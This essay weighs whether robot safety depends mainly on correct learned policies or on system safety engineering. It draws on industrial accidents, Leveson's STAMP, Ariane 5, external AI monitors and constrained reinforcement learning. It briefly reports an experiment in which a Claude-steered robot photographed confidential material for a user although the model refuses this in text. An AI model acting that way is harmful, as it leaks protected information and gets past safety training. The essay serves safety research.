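# Is Robot Safety a Matter of Correct Software or of System Safety Engineering?

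## What the dispute is about

Robot safety is the part of engineering that tries to keep self-moving machines from injuring people. Trained AI models now steer many robots, and engineers and AI researchers disagree about whether most of the safety effort should go into the model or into everything around it, meaning guards, procedures, staff and the company in charge. The disagreement is easiest to understand through an accident that happened before these models existed.

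On 25 January 1979 Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, climbed into a storage rack to get parts by hand. The rack was part of a five-storey automatic warehouse from Unit Handling Systems, a division of Litton Industries. One-ton carts on rubber wheels ran through it, with mechanical arms that put castings on the shelves and took them off. Williams climbed up because the machine had been giving workers apparently wrong counts of the parts on its shelves, according to trial testimony cited in an Associated Press report in The Michigan Daily, *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983). The carts were still running, and one came from behind and its arm hit him in the head. Nobody found his body for half an hour, according to *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026).

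The family and Litton gave different accounts in court of what should have stopped the cart. The family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn that it was near, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*. A jury awarded them $10 million against Litton, whose spokesman said "Our equipment was not at fault." Litton then made a claim against Ford. It alleged that Ford had never sent Williams to the training Litton provided, and had let him enter while the lockout system was off, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), which dates the death to 26 January. (A lockout shuts a machine down while someone is inside it.) Writing for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Levin (1989) held that Litton could not recover its settlement from Ford without an express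 contract saying so. The ruling left open whether Ford had done what Litton alleged. If both accounts are true, the cart could not detect a man in its path, and the lockout that would have made this harmless was not in use.

It is more useful to ask how Williams and a moving one-ton cart could share an aisle with nothing to stop the cart than to ask whether a bug killed him. The first question covers the machine's design, the training and the plant's rules. The second can be answered quickly, but it leads to a poor repair. There was probably a fault in the parts count, and there may also have been one in the cart, since Levin calls the machine "malfunctioning" without saying how. The wrong count gave Williams a reason to be in the rack, but a jammed casting or a broken shelf would have given another worker the same reason. If Litton had corrected only the count, the carts would still have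 run past anyone who went in.

Installing a guard does not ensure safety either. Posch describes the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, who climbed over a safety fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it. His colleagues did not know how to switch the machine off. In 1984 an American die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clear scrap from the floor, and the back end of the robot crushed him. He had finished a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

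### The control loop of a modern robot

The robots in those accidents carried out fixed programs. Many newer robots use what the field calls physical AI or embodied AI, which senses and acts on the physical world through a machine such as a robot arm, a humanoid, a car or a drone. *Embodied AI*, a policy paper by Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), concedes that "embodied AI" is partly a marketing term. A humanoid from the American company Figure is a good example because Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists the parts of its control system and their speeds.

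The loop starts with sensors. Figure's robot has cameras in its head and palms, touch sensors in its fingertips that register forces as small as three grams, and sensors that measure its joint positions. Their readings go to the learned control policy ("the policy"), a trained model that turns sensor readings, and often instructions, into movements. In Figure's design, the policy has a slow part and a fast part. The slow part interprets the scene and the request ("Carry the bowls to the counter") and passes on a goal as a string of internal numbers. The fast part combines that goal with the latest readings and outputs target positions for every joint 200 times a second. A vision-language-action model is a policy that turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into motion.

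The low-level controller then works out 1,000 times a second what each motor must do to reach those targets while the robot keeps its balance, or about five motor corrections for every new target. The motors move the limbs, which move plates and cupboard doors, and the sensors pick up the result for the next round. In Figure's robot, the low-level controller is also a trained network, and the company relies on it to make every motion smooth, stable and safe. A robot with a learned upper layer therefore does not always have a conventional, checkable layer beneath it.

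People are in the loop too. They give the instruction, walk through the workspace, hand things over, and may press the stop button. Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked on software in dangerous machines for nearly 40 years, complains in a column for Communications of the ACM that the usual diagrams leave them out. She also writes that accidents most often begin when the controller, human or computer, acts on an inaccurate model of the situation. If the family was right, Litton's carts are an extreme case, because nothing in their control system represented a person.

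Some of what shapes a robot's behaviour lies outside the kitchen or factory where it works. *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in embodied AI by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), divides these systems into four layers: the physical parts, the operating software that connects them, the algorithms that make decisions, and the remote servers that hold training data and send updates to a whole fleet. Its central observation is that a failure usually spreads beyond the layer where it began.

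Engineers can check written code against a requirement, which is a statement of what a system or component must do or must never do, more directly than they can check a learned policy. Figure says that its low-level network, with 10 million parameters, replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. To find out whether hand-written code lets an arm swing too fast, an engineer can look for the line that caps the speed and compare it with the requirement. None of the network's 10 million parameters is a speed cap. Its behaviour came from training on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, in over 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. Vision-language-action models also get their behaviour from training. *The case for physical AI safety* (Häon and Stocking, 2026) describes a common recipe in which developers take a model that already handles images and text, turn the least-used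 entries in its vocabulary into movement commands, and train it on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control. Häon and Stocking have examined the internals of such models and found that concepts from the original model survive the retraining. How those concepts combine with the movement commands is still poorly understood.

When a robot's policy is learned, a developer can still require that the robot never press on a person with more than a certain force, and can test for it. But the developer can no longer trace that requirement to a particular place in the software. For much household behaviour, nobody can write a full set of requirements. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a laboratory for physical AI safety, say that defining safe behaviour for a robot in a kitchen with a child is an open problem.

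### Correct, reliable, safe

Four terms are central to this dispute, and people don't distinguish them in everyday speech. Suppose a home robot makes tea. Its requirement is to pour 250 millilitres of near-boiling water into the mug on the counter when someone asks.

Software is correct if it meets its requirements. If a robot is required to pour a certain amount of hot water into a mug on request, and it does, its software is correct. Reliability is the probability that something performs its specified function for a given time, so a robot that pours for a year without a miss is highly reliable. If someone reaches for the mug during a pour, the same robot keeps pouring, as specified, and scalds their hand. Nothing has broken, and the software has met its requirements, which included nothing about hands. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) also uses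 hot water to make the point that an instruction can be fine or dangerous depending on what is in the room.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to harm. Here the hazard is hot water moving close enough to reach a person. Neither the kettle nor the software creates this hazard alone, because it also requires a person nearby.

A robot can also be unreliable but safe. If it gives up on one pour in five and leaves the kettle on its base, it is unreliable, but those failures don't scald anyone. Work on reliability can even make a robot less safe. In a demonstration video of Figure's newer model, Helix 2.5, the robot missed its first grasp on the last object it was tidying up and tried again from another angle instead of stopping for help. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 called this the most impressive detail of the video in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling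 Law* (2026). That judgement is reasonable for clutter on a living-room floor, but retrying after a failed grasp may not be safe with a full kettle.

Safety is harder to define. Car makers define it as "absence of unreasonable risk". Koopman (2025), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University known for work on self-driving cars, finds this too weak because in practice it means a product is not dangerous enough to recall. Koopman (2024) sets a stricter standard, that a system must meet all its safety constraints throughout its life. One such constraint for the tea robot might be that no hot water moves while a person is within splashing distance. This constraint applies to the robot, the kettle and the kitchen together, and an engineer could meet it with a better control policy, a lidded spout, or a rule about where people stand.

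### Two answers

One answer is that a better policy will prevent most of the harm. As robots take on open-ended chores, the dangerous movements look physically ordinary. In an example from the 2026 essay *Open questions in physical AI safety*, an arm that slowly and gently puts a soft toy on a hot stove exceeds no force limit and bumps into nobody. The essay argues that current effort "guards the wrong layer", because engineers know how to stop a robot from hitting people but almost nothing checks whether its decisions make sense. Telling a mug from a hand, or a safe shelf from a hot one, requires an understanding of the scene, and that understanding is in the policy. Policies are also improving quickly. Figure tested Helix 2.5 in 30 homes that were new to it, and reported that more pretraining, with everything else unchanged, raised the success rate in unfamiliar settings from 9% to 56%.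 Those percentages measure how reliably the robot completes chores, so the argument assumes that harm will fall along with failure. On this view, a cart that could see would have stopped for Robert Williams whether or not it had been locked out.

The other answer is that the policy will always make some mistakes, and that designing the system to allow for them will prevent most of the harm. This approach, system safety engineering, means finding the hazards of the whole system, including its people, and designing to remove or contain them. Aerospace engineers created it in the 1950s for American intercontinental missiles, as Leveson explains in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*. She is its best-known advocate in software, and Koopman is its best-known advocate in self-driving cars. Its tools include fences, limits on force and speed, independent stops, training, and rules about who may enter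 and when. Such measures made industrial robots much safer, and the international standard for these robots, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. Feng and colleagues think developers of embodied AI have instead come to prioritise precise algorithms and low cost, with protective mechanisms as an afterthought. The cart that can see has to recognise a person every time, even in bad light and from behind, while a lockout that cuts the power protects anyone in the aisle without having to recognise them.

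Correct software and system safety engineering both have weaknesses as answers. Häon and Stocking put the success rates in published research on robot models at around 80% to 90% in controlled tests, which is far too low to trust with people's physical safety. They expect developers to fix the ordinary failures for commercial reasons, and worry more about models that test well and then do harm in use. Alt and colleagues object to relying on system safety engineering because existing standards aim to prevent forceful collisions, while nearly every household task requires contact. For example, a robot can't help someone out of bed from behind a fence.

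Few people fully accept one answer and reject the other. The essay that criticises a focus on the wrong layer also recommends a check outside the model that the model cannot bypass. The Penn researchers and their co-authors recommend explicit rules for the model, training on safety data, and checkpoints at several stages of the robot's software. Perlo and colleagues call for measures in the model, in the application and in the organisation that runs it. Many developers combine the two approaches, so the dispute is about where most of the effort should go and who has to prove what.

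The burden of proof affects how much a good record counts. Say the tea robot has poured 10,000 cups without a scald, and its maker wants to remove the sensor that halts the pour when a hand comes near. Those cups are a good argument for removing it if the policy's record is the main evidence of safety. But if the system has to be shown to be safe even with a policy that errs, they prove little until someone explains what happens when the policy is wrong. There is no settled practice. James (2026) reports that Koopman said at a June 2026 conference that "everyone is struggling" with how to design such machines for safety, evaluate them, and decide whether one is acceptably safe.

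### What each answer predicts

If the better-policy answer is right, most reported accidents should result from a decision in which the policy misread the scene or chose badly, and a more capable policy with the same sensor readings would have acted differently. Injuries per hour of work should fall as policies improve, even where guards and staffing stay the same. Retraining after an accident should prevent more accidents of that kind. Many of the worst accidents should be ones that no speed limit or emergency stop could have prevented, because the movement looked harmless until it had done its damage.

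If robot safety is a matter of system safety engineering, investigators will often find bad decisions by the policy, but seldom as the only problem. They will also find a missing guard, out-of-date information, an untrained worker or a request nobody foresaw, and in some accidents the policy will have made no error. Better policies will prevent some accidents, and those that remain will mostly involve maintenance, handovers between robot and human, or rare conditions. Fixing only the policy will leave a similar accident possible, as correcting only the parts count would have at Flat Rock.

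Counting causes in accident reports is a weak way to choose between the two answers, because an investigator who looks for a bad decision will usually find one, and so will an investigator who looks for a missing guard. Comparing workplaces and observing the effects of changes gives better evidence. Two companies that run the same policy on similar work, but with different guards and training, should have similar injury rates if the policy matters most, and different rates if the guards and training do. According to *Open questions in physical AI safety*, the case for enforcing safety outside the model would be weaker if safety trained into the policy held up in the field, both under deliberate attack and under distribution shift, where the situations a policy meets in use differ from those it was trained on. A run of injuries in well-guarded workplaces, caused by gentle movements that every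 limit allowed, would also count against the system answer, at least in the form that relies on guards.

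## Why software without errors can still cause harm

The tea robot that scalds a hand while meeting all its requirements is an invented example. Nancy Leveson argues that real accidents involving software nearly always resemble it. The argument of her 2020 column in Communications of the ACM runs roughly like this:

1. Software cannot burn or crush anyone. Physical harm usually takes physical energy, and software only sends the signals that direct a machine's energy. Safety therefore belongs to the machine, its software and its surroundings together.
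2. An accident can happen while every part, software included, does what its specification calls for, because the parts affect one another in a way nobody planned.
3. Virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. The engineers asked for something dangerous, or left something out.
4. Testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program matches its specification) compare software with its requirements. Neither can show that the requirements are safe.
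5. So software that meets its requirements can still cause harm, and the most effective way to prevent harm is to work on the safety requirements, which takes knowledge of the whole system.

A single good example is enough to show that correct software can cause harm, but the advice about where to put the effort needs more evidence because it depends on the frequency claim "virtually all".

### Accidents in which nothing broke

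Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) gives an example from a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water that kept the reaction from overheating. The programmers had instructions that if anything in the plant went wrong, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The catalyst was already in the reactor, but the computer had only begun to increase the flow of water. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and a relief valve vented the contents into the air.

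The valves worked and the program did what its programmers intended, so more reliable parts would not have helped. The software needed one more requirement, to always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. A programmer could not have found that requirement by reading the code, because finding it takes knowledge of what the reactor does without water.

Leveson built a general theory on such cases, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Older methods explain an accident as a chain of events and look for the link that broke. STAMP treats it as a failure of control: some constraint had to hold, such as water before catalyst, and nothing enforced it. The investigator asks what should have enforced it and why that did not work, first at the machine and then upwards through operators, managers, regulators and the legislature. (STPA, a hazard analysis, applies the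 same idea before an accident.)

Peter Ladkin, who works on a rival method, points out that STAMP can count a missing control as a cause of an accident even if its absence didn't matter. Ladkin (2018), in *Component Reliability and System Safety*, recalls a 2003 workshop paper that applied STAMP to a railway derailment and classed the lack of channels for lower ranks to report to higher ones as a cause. He writes that German railways could have replied that they had run that way for 150 years with few such accidents.

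STAMP also includes the inaccurate models that Leveson sees behind so many accidents. A thermostat's model may be a single temperature, while a pilot's covers the whole aircraft, and a wrong model leads to a command that would suit some other situation. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) describes an Airbus A320 that landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993. To keep pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, the software was required to disable it unless the wheels were turning. The plane skimmed on the water and its wheels did not turn, so the software disabled reverse thrust as required, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Jackson, who says the account is simplified, thinks a requirement about being on the ground, instead of about wheel signals, might have led someone to notice that the signals don't always show whether the plane is on the ground.

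### From Ariane 4 to Ariane 5

Software that is safe in one machine can be disastrous in another. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused software from Ariane 4 in its inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's attitude and movement. Leveson calls that software perfectly safe in Ariane 4. On Ariane 5's first flight, in 1996, a value for horizontal velocity grew too large for the variable that held it. According to the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), the variable belonged to a function that Ariane 5 did not need.

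The rocket carried two of these units, which failed 72 milliseconds apart, according to BTW Media's account of the official inquiry. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which read it as flight data. The computer was now a controller with a wrong model of the rocket's motion, and it swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned so sharply against the airflow that its boosters broke away, which triggered its self-destruction about 39 seconds into the flight sequence.

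Experts disagreed about whether software errors caused the Ariane 5 Flight 501 failure. The inquiry board blamed "specification and design errors in the software" (quoted in ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of inquiry board report*, 1996). In *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, replied that the software had neither kind of error. He blamed a failure to capture what Ariane 5 and its environment required, along with the design and sizing of the on-board computing system. Both accounts start from the same sequence of failures, but the accident would count as a software error only under the board's.

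### The requirement nobody wrote

Philip Koopman applies the argument to robots in the book *Embodied AI Safety* (2025). In an interview about the book on *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, an episode of the Embedded podcast, he said that people take safety to mean correct code, but "absolutely defect free code" can carry out dangerous requirements. He gave the example of rental scooters that had braked hard while moving and thrown their riders. He did not remember the details, but hypothesized that the payment system might wrongly decide that a rider has not paid, and the software might then brake hard without checking whether the scooter is moving. The injuries were real, and Koopman said this happened more than once, but he could not remember a recall that exactly matched the payment explanation.

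In his version, the scooter is required to stop when the rider has not paid and when the rider brakes, and the software meets both requirements perfectly. No requirement limits how hard the scooter may brake at speed, so nobody tests for it. Elecia White, the other host, suggested brakes too weak to throw anyone. Koopman agreed, because the remedy does not have to be software. With such brakes, the reason for the stop would no longer matter to the rider's safety. He also said that very bad code is hard to make safe, so he isn't dismissing correctness.

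The National Research Council describes a documented case of this kind. An American soldier in Afghanistan entered the coordinates for an air strike into a GPS receiver, saw a low-battery light, changed the battery and pressed "Fire". The designers had made the receiver reset the coordinates to its own position after a battery change. The strike reportedly killed three soldiers. Requiring a minimum distance between the target and the receiver would have caught the error, and the council thinks a hazard analysis should have revealed the need for that requirement.

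### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International also want a systems approach, but for a different reason. They contrast "safe AI", which means making the model itself trustworthy, with "safe use of AI", which means building a system that stays safe around a model nobody fully trusts. They would treat the model as an untrusted black box, since nobody knows exactly how it works, and have something outside it check or limit its output as it runs. They call the problem of "aligning" opaque models, or making their behaviour match what people want, intractable.

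How well this works depends on how much of the system is AI. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a continuum from AI that only perceives to AI that does everything. Near the perception end are self-driving cars that still contain plenty of conventional engineering, which can guard the AI parts. Next come systems built for one purpose, such as logistics, which lets engineers list the hazards and work out how dependable the system has to be. Further along, AI supplies most of the function and the rest is a wrapper, often around a general-purpose language model. Developers of these systems tend to put the safeguards into the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is bound to be imperfect because such models have huge numbers of individually rare defects. At the far end, a general model does any task that a person could do at a computer, and it is hard even to specify a correct result.

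Figure's humanoid uses trained networks all the way from the cameras to the motor commands, which puts it well towards the fully AI end of the spectrum. This is awkward for Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal. Conventional software can cap an arm's speed, but a check that stops a robot from putting a soft toy on a hot stove has to recognise toys and stoves, so it needs AI as well. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and want AI checkers that differ from the model they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. But a developer who had a demonstrably more reliable model for judging kitchen scenes would naturally build it into the policy. The checker's task is easier, though, because it only has to reject unsafe actions.

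"Intractable" is also a stronger word than the two-page paper supports. The paper gives reasons to expect that training will leave defects, but no reason why those defects could not become rare enough to accept. It describes internal tuning as "welcome and necessary", though not sufficient.

Leveson's argument would apply even to a program with no errors. Bloomfield and Rushby's argument depends on the model having errors, so it would get weaker if control policies improved a great deal.

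### Is it true of virtually all accidents?

Leveson writes that of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen in 40 years, none involved "erroneous implementation of correct, complete, and safe requirements". Her evidence is the reports she has read rather than a systematic sample, and her column does not explain how she chose or classified them. The word "complete" also makes her claim hard to refute, because after almost any accident someone can write a requirement that would have prevented it and conclude that the original requirements were incomplete.

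Leveson's own earlier work shows how loose this kind of sorting by cause is. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, after a pilot typed R instead of ROZO into the flight computer and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Her 2004 paper lists seven explanations for the crash, including a rushed pilot, inconsistent charts, poor training and the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. Each fully explains the events, she writes, and choosing only one may reveal more about the person choosing than about the accident. The same caution applies when "unsafe requirements" are given as the cause of an accident.

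Requirements errors also rank first in other counts, but by a smaller margin. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive analysed 34 control system failures and found inadequate specification to be the primary cause in 44% of them. Changes after commissioning accounted for 20%, design and implementation for 15%, operation and maintenance for another 15%, and installation for 6%. The sample is small, and the analysis in HSE's *Out of control* (2003) dates from 1995. The National Research Council found that requirements errors were by far the largest class of problem, and cited a study of fatal accidents in which coding bugs made up only 3% of the failures due to developers' mistakes. But it also found the data on software failures so incomplete that objective evaluation was difficult, if not impossible.

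Some accidents appear to be counterexamples. In February 1991 an Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia, and a government investigation found that a Patriot battery had failed to intercept it because of a software error. Squair (2017), in *Bursting the anti formal methods bubble*, attributes patient deaths from the Therac radiotherapy machine to race conditions, errors that appear only when events happen in a particular order. Leveson co-wrote a well-known investigation of the Therac-25 accidents, so she presumably traces those errors back to inadequate requirements. That reading is defensible, but it makes "inadequate requirements" a broad category.

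Aviation fits the argument best. Dewi Daniels, a software safety consultant, wrote in 2020 that no airliner had been lost in passenger service because software implemented its requirements incorrectly. Ladkin (2020), in *Correctness by Construction*, agreed, but replied that there could well have been three such losses without luck and piloting skill. One of these near-losses involved a Boeing 777 flying out of Perth in 2005. According to the National Research Council, an onboard computer had recorded the failure of one of its motion sensors, but a software flaw kept it from checking the sensor's status again after a restart. The pilot received simultaneous warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was nearly stalling, and the automatic throttle made the aircraft climb 2,000 feet.

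The effort put into making code correct may also help explain aviation's record. Ladkin accepts that most mission failures of "carefully developed" systems come from a mismatch between the requirements and actual conditions. But if developers have already removed most of the coding errors, most of the remaining failures will come from requirements errors. The low share of coding errors is partly a result of checking for them, so it isn't a reason to check less. We also can't infer much from it about a robot from a start-up that has never worked to aviation's standards. Ladkin adds that civil air transport became very safe through rigorous attention to the reliability of each component, an approach Leveson finds insufficient.

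Security is a clearer exception. The National Research Council says the overwhelming majority of reported vulnerabilities are in the implementation. A coding error that lets an intruder send commands to a fleet of robots could injure people even if every safety requirement was sound.

The evidence makes it likely that bad or missing requirements are the largest source of software-related accidents in carefully engineered industries. It doesn't show that they cause "virtually all" of these accidents, and there are enough others for correct code to matter.

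### What the formal-methods side replied

Researchers who prove programs correct mostly agree with Leveson in their published replies. Her column accused the National Research Council study of proposing to design the software first and generate the requirements later. The study's editors, Daniel Jackson, Lynette Millett and Martyn Thomas, answered in a letter to Communications of the ACM that it makes the same arguments she does. Leveson reread the study and apologised. The editors' one disagreement with her is over analysing a finished design for safety. They object to this and want engineers to shape the design from the start so that a convincing argument for its safety is easier to make.

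Michael Jackson, a British specialist in software requirements, took a similar position in a message that Daniels quotes in *Correctness by Construction* (2020). He called formal methods invaluable for avoiding errors of reasoning, but thought that a poor fit between the formal model and the world might cause more failures. He asked whether errors in the code had caused the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Ladkin answered that aerospace engineers had got the system requirements wrong. The aircraft's MCAS software relied on a single sensor and pushed the nose down when that sensor showed it pointing too high. If the sensor stuck at a high reading, pushing the nose down did not lower the reading, so the software pushed again. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted activation in about four seconds, but the result could be catastrophic if they took more than ten.

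Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Role, cost, and complexity of software in the real-world* that the costs of major software failures over the past 40 years justify verification. Leveson would ask how many of those failures a proof would have prevented, which again depends on how their causes are classified.

A more direct answer is to include the physical world in the proof. Leveson says that formal verification shows only that two formal models agree, and that no complete model of a complex physical system exists. But one of those models can describe moving machinery. In *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems*, Muehlhauser credits Platzer's KeYmaera tool with verifying that trains do not collide under the European Train Control System. Platzer distinguishes "did I build the system right?" from "did I build the right system?", and his proofs address the first.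 They cover only what the model includes. That may be enough for trains, which stay on rails and follow common signalling rules, but nobody has a comparable model of a kitchen with a child in it.

### Learned policies and a wider meaning of "correct"

Leveson's evidence comes from software written to meet requirements, whereas a learned policy has no full set of written requirements. In one way this strengthens her argument, because if unsafe omissions are common where engineers try to write everything down, they should be more common where training examples replace most of the specification. For example, the recordings used to train a policy to pour tea may never show a hand reaching for the mug.

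Learned policies can also fail to meet a safe requirement. For example, a developer may require that a robot never pour on a hand, but the policy may mistake a hand for a mug. Leveson reports no case of software failing to meet a safe requirement among hundreds of accidents, but such failures could be common with learned policies. Her historical finding is therefore little evidence of how often these policies will fail this way. Her account of accidents caused by a controller's wrong model of its surroundings applies better, since one of her examples is a driver, human or computer, who does not see a pedestrian and so does not brake.

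Someone who favours better policies can reply that "meets its written requirements" was always too narrow a definition of "correct". Daniel Jackson comes close to this view when he says a radiotherapy system's critical property is that the patient does not receive an excessive dose, whatever the code computes. If a correct policy is one that acts rightly in the world, then a correct tea robot does not scald people, and the two answers seem to become the same.

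If software counts as correct only when the robot's policy acts rightly in every situation, correctness and safety describe the same goal. For a robot pouring water from a kettle, however, whether the policy acts rightly depends on the kettle, the sensors and the people in the room, so nobody can establish it by examining the policy alone. Accepting this definition therefore means accepting Leveson's point that safety is a property of the whole system. Nor can any policy respond to a hand that its sensors miss, or stop water that has already left the spout.

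The two answers still lead to different work. Someone who relies on the policy to act correctly will train it to notice hands, and will treat a drop in its errors as evidence of safety. A system safety engineer will ask what happens when the policy misses a hand, and might fit a spout that releases water only when its tip is inside a mug. The spout would need its own tests, but they would not depend on how well the policy recognises hands.

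## How a learned policy is made safer

Many household dangers, such as the soft toy on the hot stove, have no mechanical fix like the spout that opens only inside a mug. The toy example comes from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that also mentions serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy and pointing a knife at a person.

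The 2026 forum essay that said current effort "guards the wrong layer" distinguishes action safety from decision safety. Action safety means that the robot's motion doesn't cause a collision or exceed a safe force. Decision safety means that the action is right in its context. For example, the same arm movement that harmlessly leaves a knife near an adult creates an emergency if the person is a toddler. A force limit can't distinguish these cases, so the robot also needs a model that can recognise a toddler.

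That model could be a separate checker, as Bloomfield and Rushby propose. However, when a checker rejects an action, the robot is still holding the knife. Stopping is often safe for a factory arm but much less safe for a robot holding a blade or a hot pan near a child. The robot still needs the policy to produce a better action. This is the strongest reason to work on the policy even if a good checker is available.

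Häon and Stocking launched the Physical AI Safety Institute, a nonprofit, to build up this kind of research. *The case for physical AI safety* calls for methods to interpret robot foundation models (the large general models behind many new policies), align them with what people want, and control them. Häon and Stocking count more than $18.7 billion raised by companies building such models or the humanoids that use them, and know of almost no money dedicated to their safety. They are asking for donations, so they have a financial interest in saying the field is neglected. But Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, reviewed research on robot manipulation up to April 2026 and also found limited evidence for safety built into the policy.

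Safety training for chatbots may not carry over to robots. Häon and Stocking cite an experiment in which Anthropic's language model Claude steered a robot and used its camera to photograph confidential material for a user, although the same model refuses to give away secrets in text. Broad training data could fix this, but collecting it on robots is slow and expensive.

### Safer demonstrations

Most vision-language-action models learn by imitating recordings of people steering a robot. In a given situation, the trained policy chooses each action with roughly the same probability as the demonstrators did. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that this reproduces only behaviour found in the demonstrations, and that even a well-trained policy cannot guarantee safe execution. According to *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), such policies also have no representation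 of what their actions will cause and no mechanism for declining to act.

Developers can make a learned policy safer by training it on better demonstrations. For the tea robot, they can add recordings in which a hand reaches for the mug and the demonstrator tips the kettle back. The worst cases require artificial data, because nobody should film a real toddler reaching for boiling water.

Sermanet and colleagues made some of their training data from ordinary pictures of homes and offices. A model that handles images and text suggested a dangerous addition to each picture, such as a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it. The first model then wrote about 288,000 instructions for the new scenes, some harmless and some harmful. Another 2.3 million instructions came from reports of injuries treated in American emergency departments. All of this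 data consists of pictures and sentences, so it can teach a model that pouring near a child is wrong, but not which motor commands would make an arm stop pouring.

Developers can also train the policy on people's preferences between recorded attempts at a task, as they do with chatbots. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that this is harder with robots, because real-world attempts are expensive and unsafe ones have physical consequences.

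### Constrained reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy makes its own attempts, receives a score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Recent uses of it on vision-language-action models still mainly reward finishing the task, according to *VLA-Stem* (2026). Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost for breaking safety rules, and a limit on that cost:

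maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here R(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect in a run, C(π) is the total cost it can expect, and d is the limit. A standard way to solve the problem is to combine everything into one score, using a multiplier λ that acts as a price on cost:

R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy with λ held fixed and adjusting λ. λ increases when the policy's cost is above the limit and decreases when the cost is below it, but never goes below zero.

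Suppose someone's hand is near the mug when the tea robot is due to pour. Pouring at once earns a reward of 10. In half of such pours, the water comes within splashing distance of the hand, which has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is 0.5. Waiting earns only 8 because the tea is late, and its expected cost is 0.1 because hands sometimes come back. The limit d is 0.2. The term λ × d is the same for both actions, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

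| Multiplier λ | Pour at once (10 − 0.5λ) | Wait (8 − 0.1λ) | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | Pour at once |
| 4 | 8 | 7.6 | Pour at once |
| 6 | 7 | 7.4 | Wait |

The two actions score equally when the multiplier λ is 5. Always pouring at once breaks the limit, so training raises λ until waiting scores higher. But always waiting keeps the average cost below the limit, so training then lowers λ again. The best policy under this limit pours at once a quarter of the time and waits otherwise. It earns a reward of 8.5 by using the full average cost of 0.2 that the limit allows.

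A policy that learns from its own safety violations has to commit some, so most of this training happens in simulation. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead uses a video model to predict what would follow each action, and estimates from the predicted images how unsafe the action would be. The policy can then make its mistakes in the predictions, but it will learn the wrong behavior wherever the video model mispredicts how water splashes or a knife falls.

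### The SafeVLA experiments

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe *SafeVLA* as the first systematic attempt to build safety constraints into vision-language-action models in this way. They started with a policy trained by imitation and put it in simulated homes, drawn from a collection of 150,000 scenes, where it had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The scenes contained five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that had passed out of view, fragile things close together, objects balanced on an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation counted as 1. They mainly compared SafeVLA with FLaRe, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to improve only task success.

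| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

The total cost over the three tasks fell by 84%, and success rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues also gave the policies goals that they could almost never achieve. FLaRe's policy had an average cost of 71.7 because it did things like collide repeatedly with the same obstacles, while SafeVLA's had an average cost of 2.2 and often stopped after a while. This matters for a home robot, which will often receive requests it cannot carry out.

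All of these numbers come from simulation. Zhang and colleagues also ran a policy on a real two-armed robot that picked up objects, and published videos of it avoiding obstacles, but they reported no success or violation rates for it. Other pretrained models converted the real robot's camera images into object positions for the policy, so the demonstration provides little evidence about whether the policy itself can detect a danger in a raw image.

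### What a cost limit leaves out

The limit in these experiments was 20% of the number of violations that FLaRe's policy had settled at. For finding an object, that allows about 2.3 violations per run. This is a sensible way to compare training methods, but it isn't based on what a household would accept.

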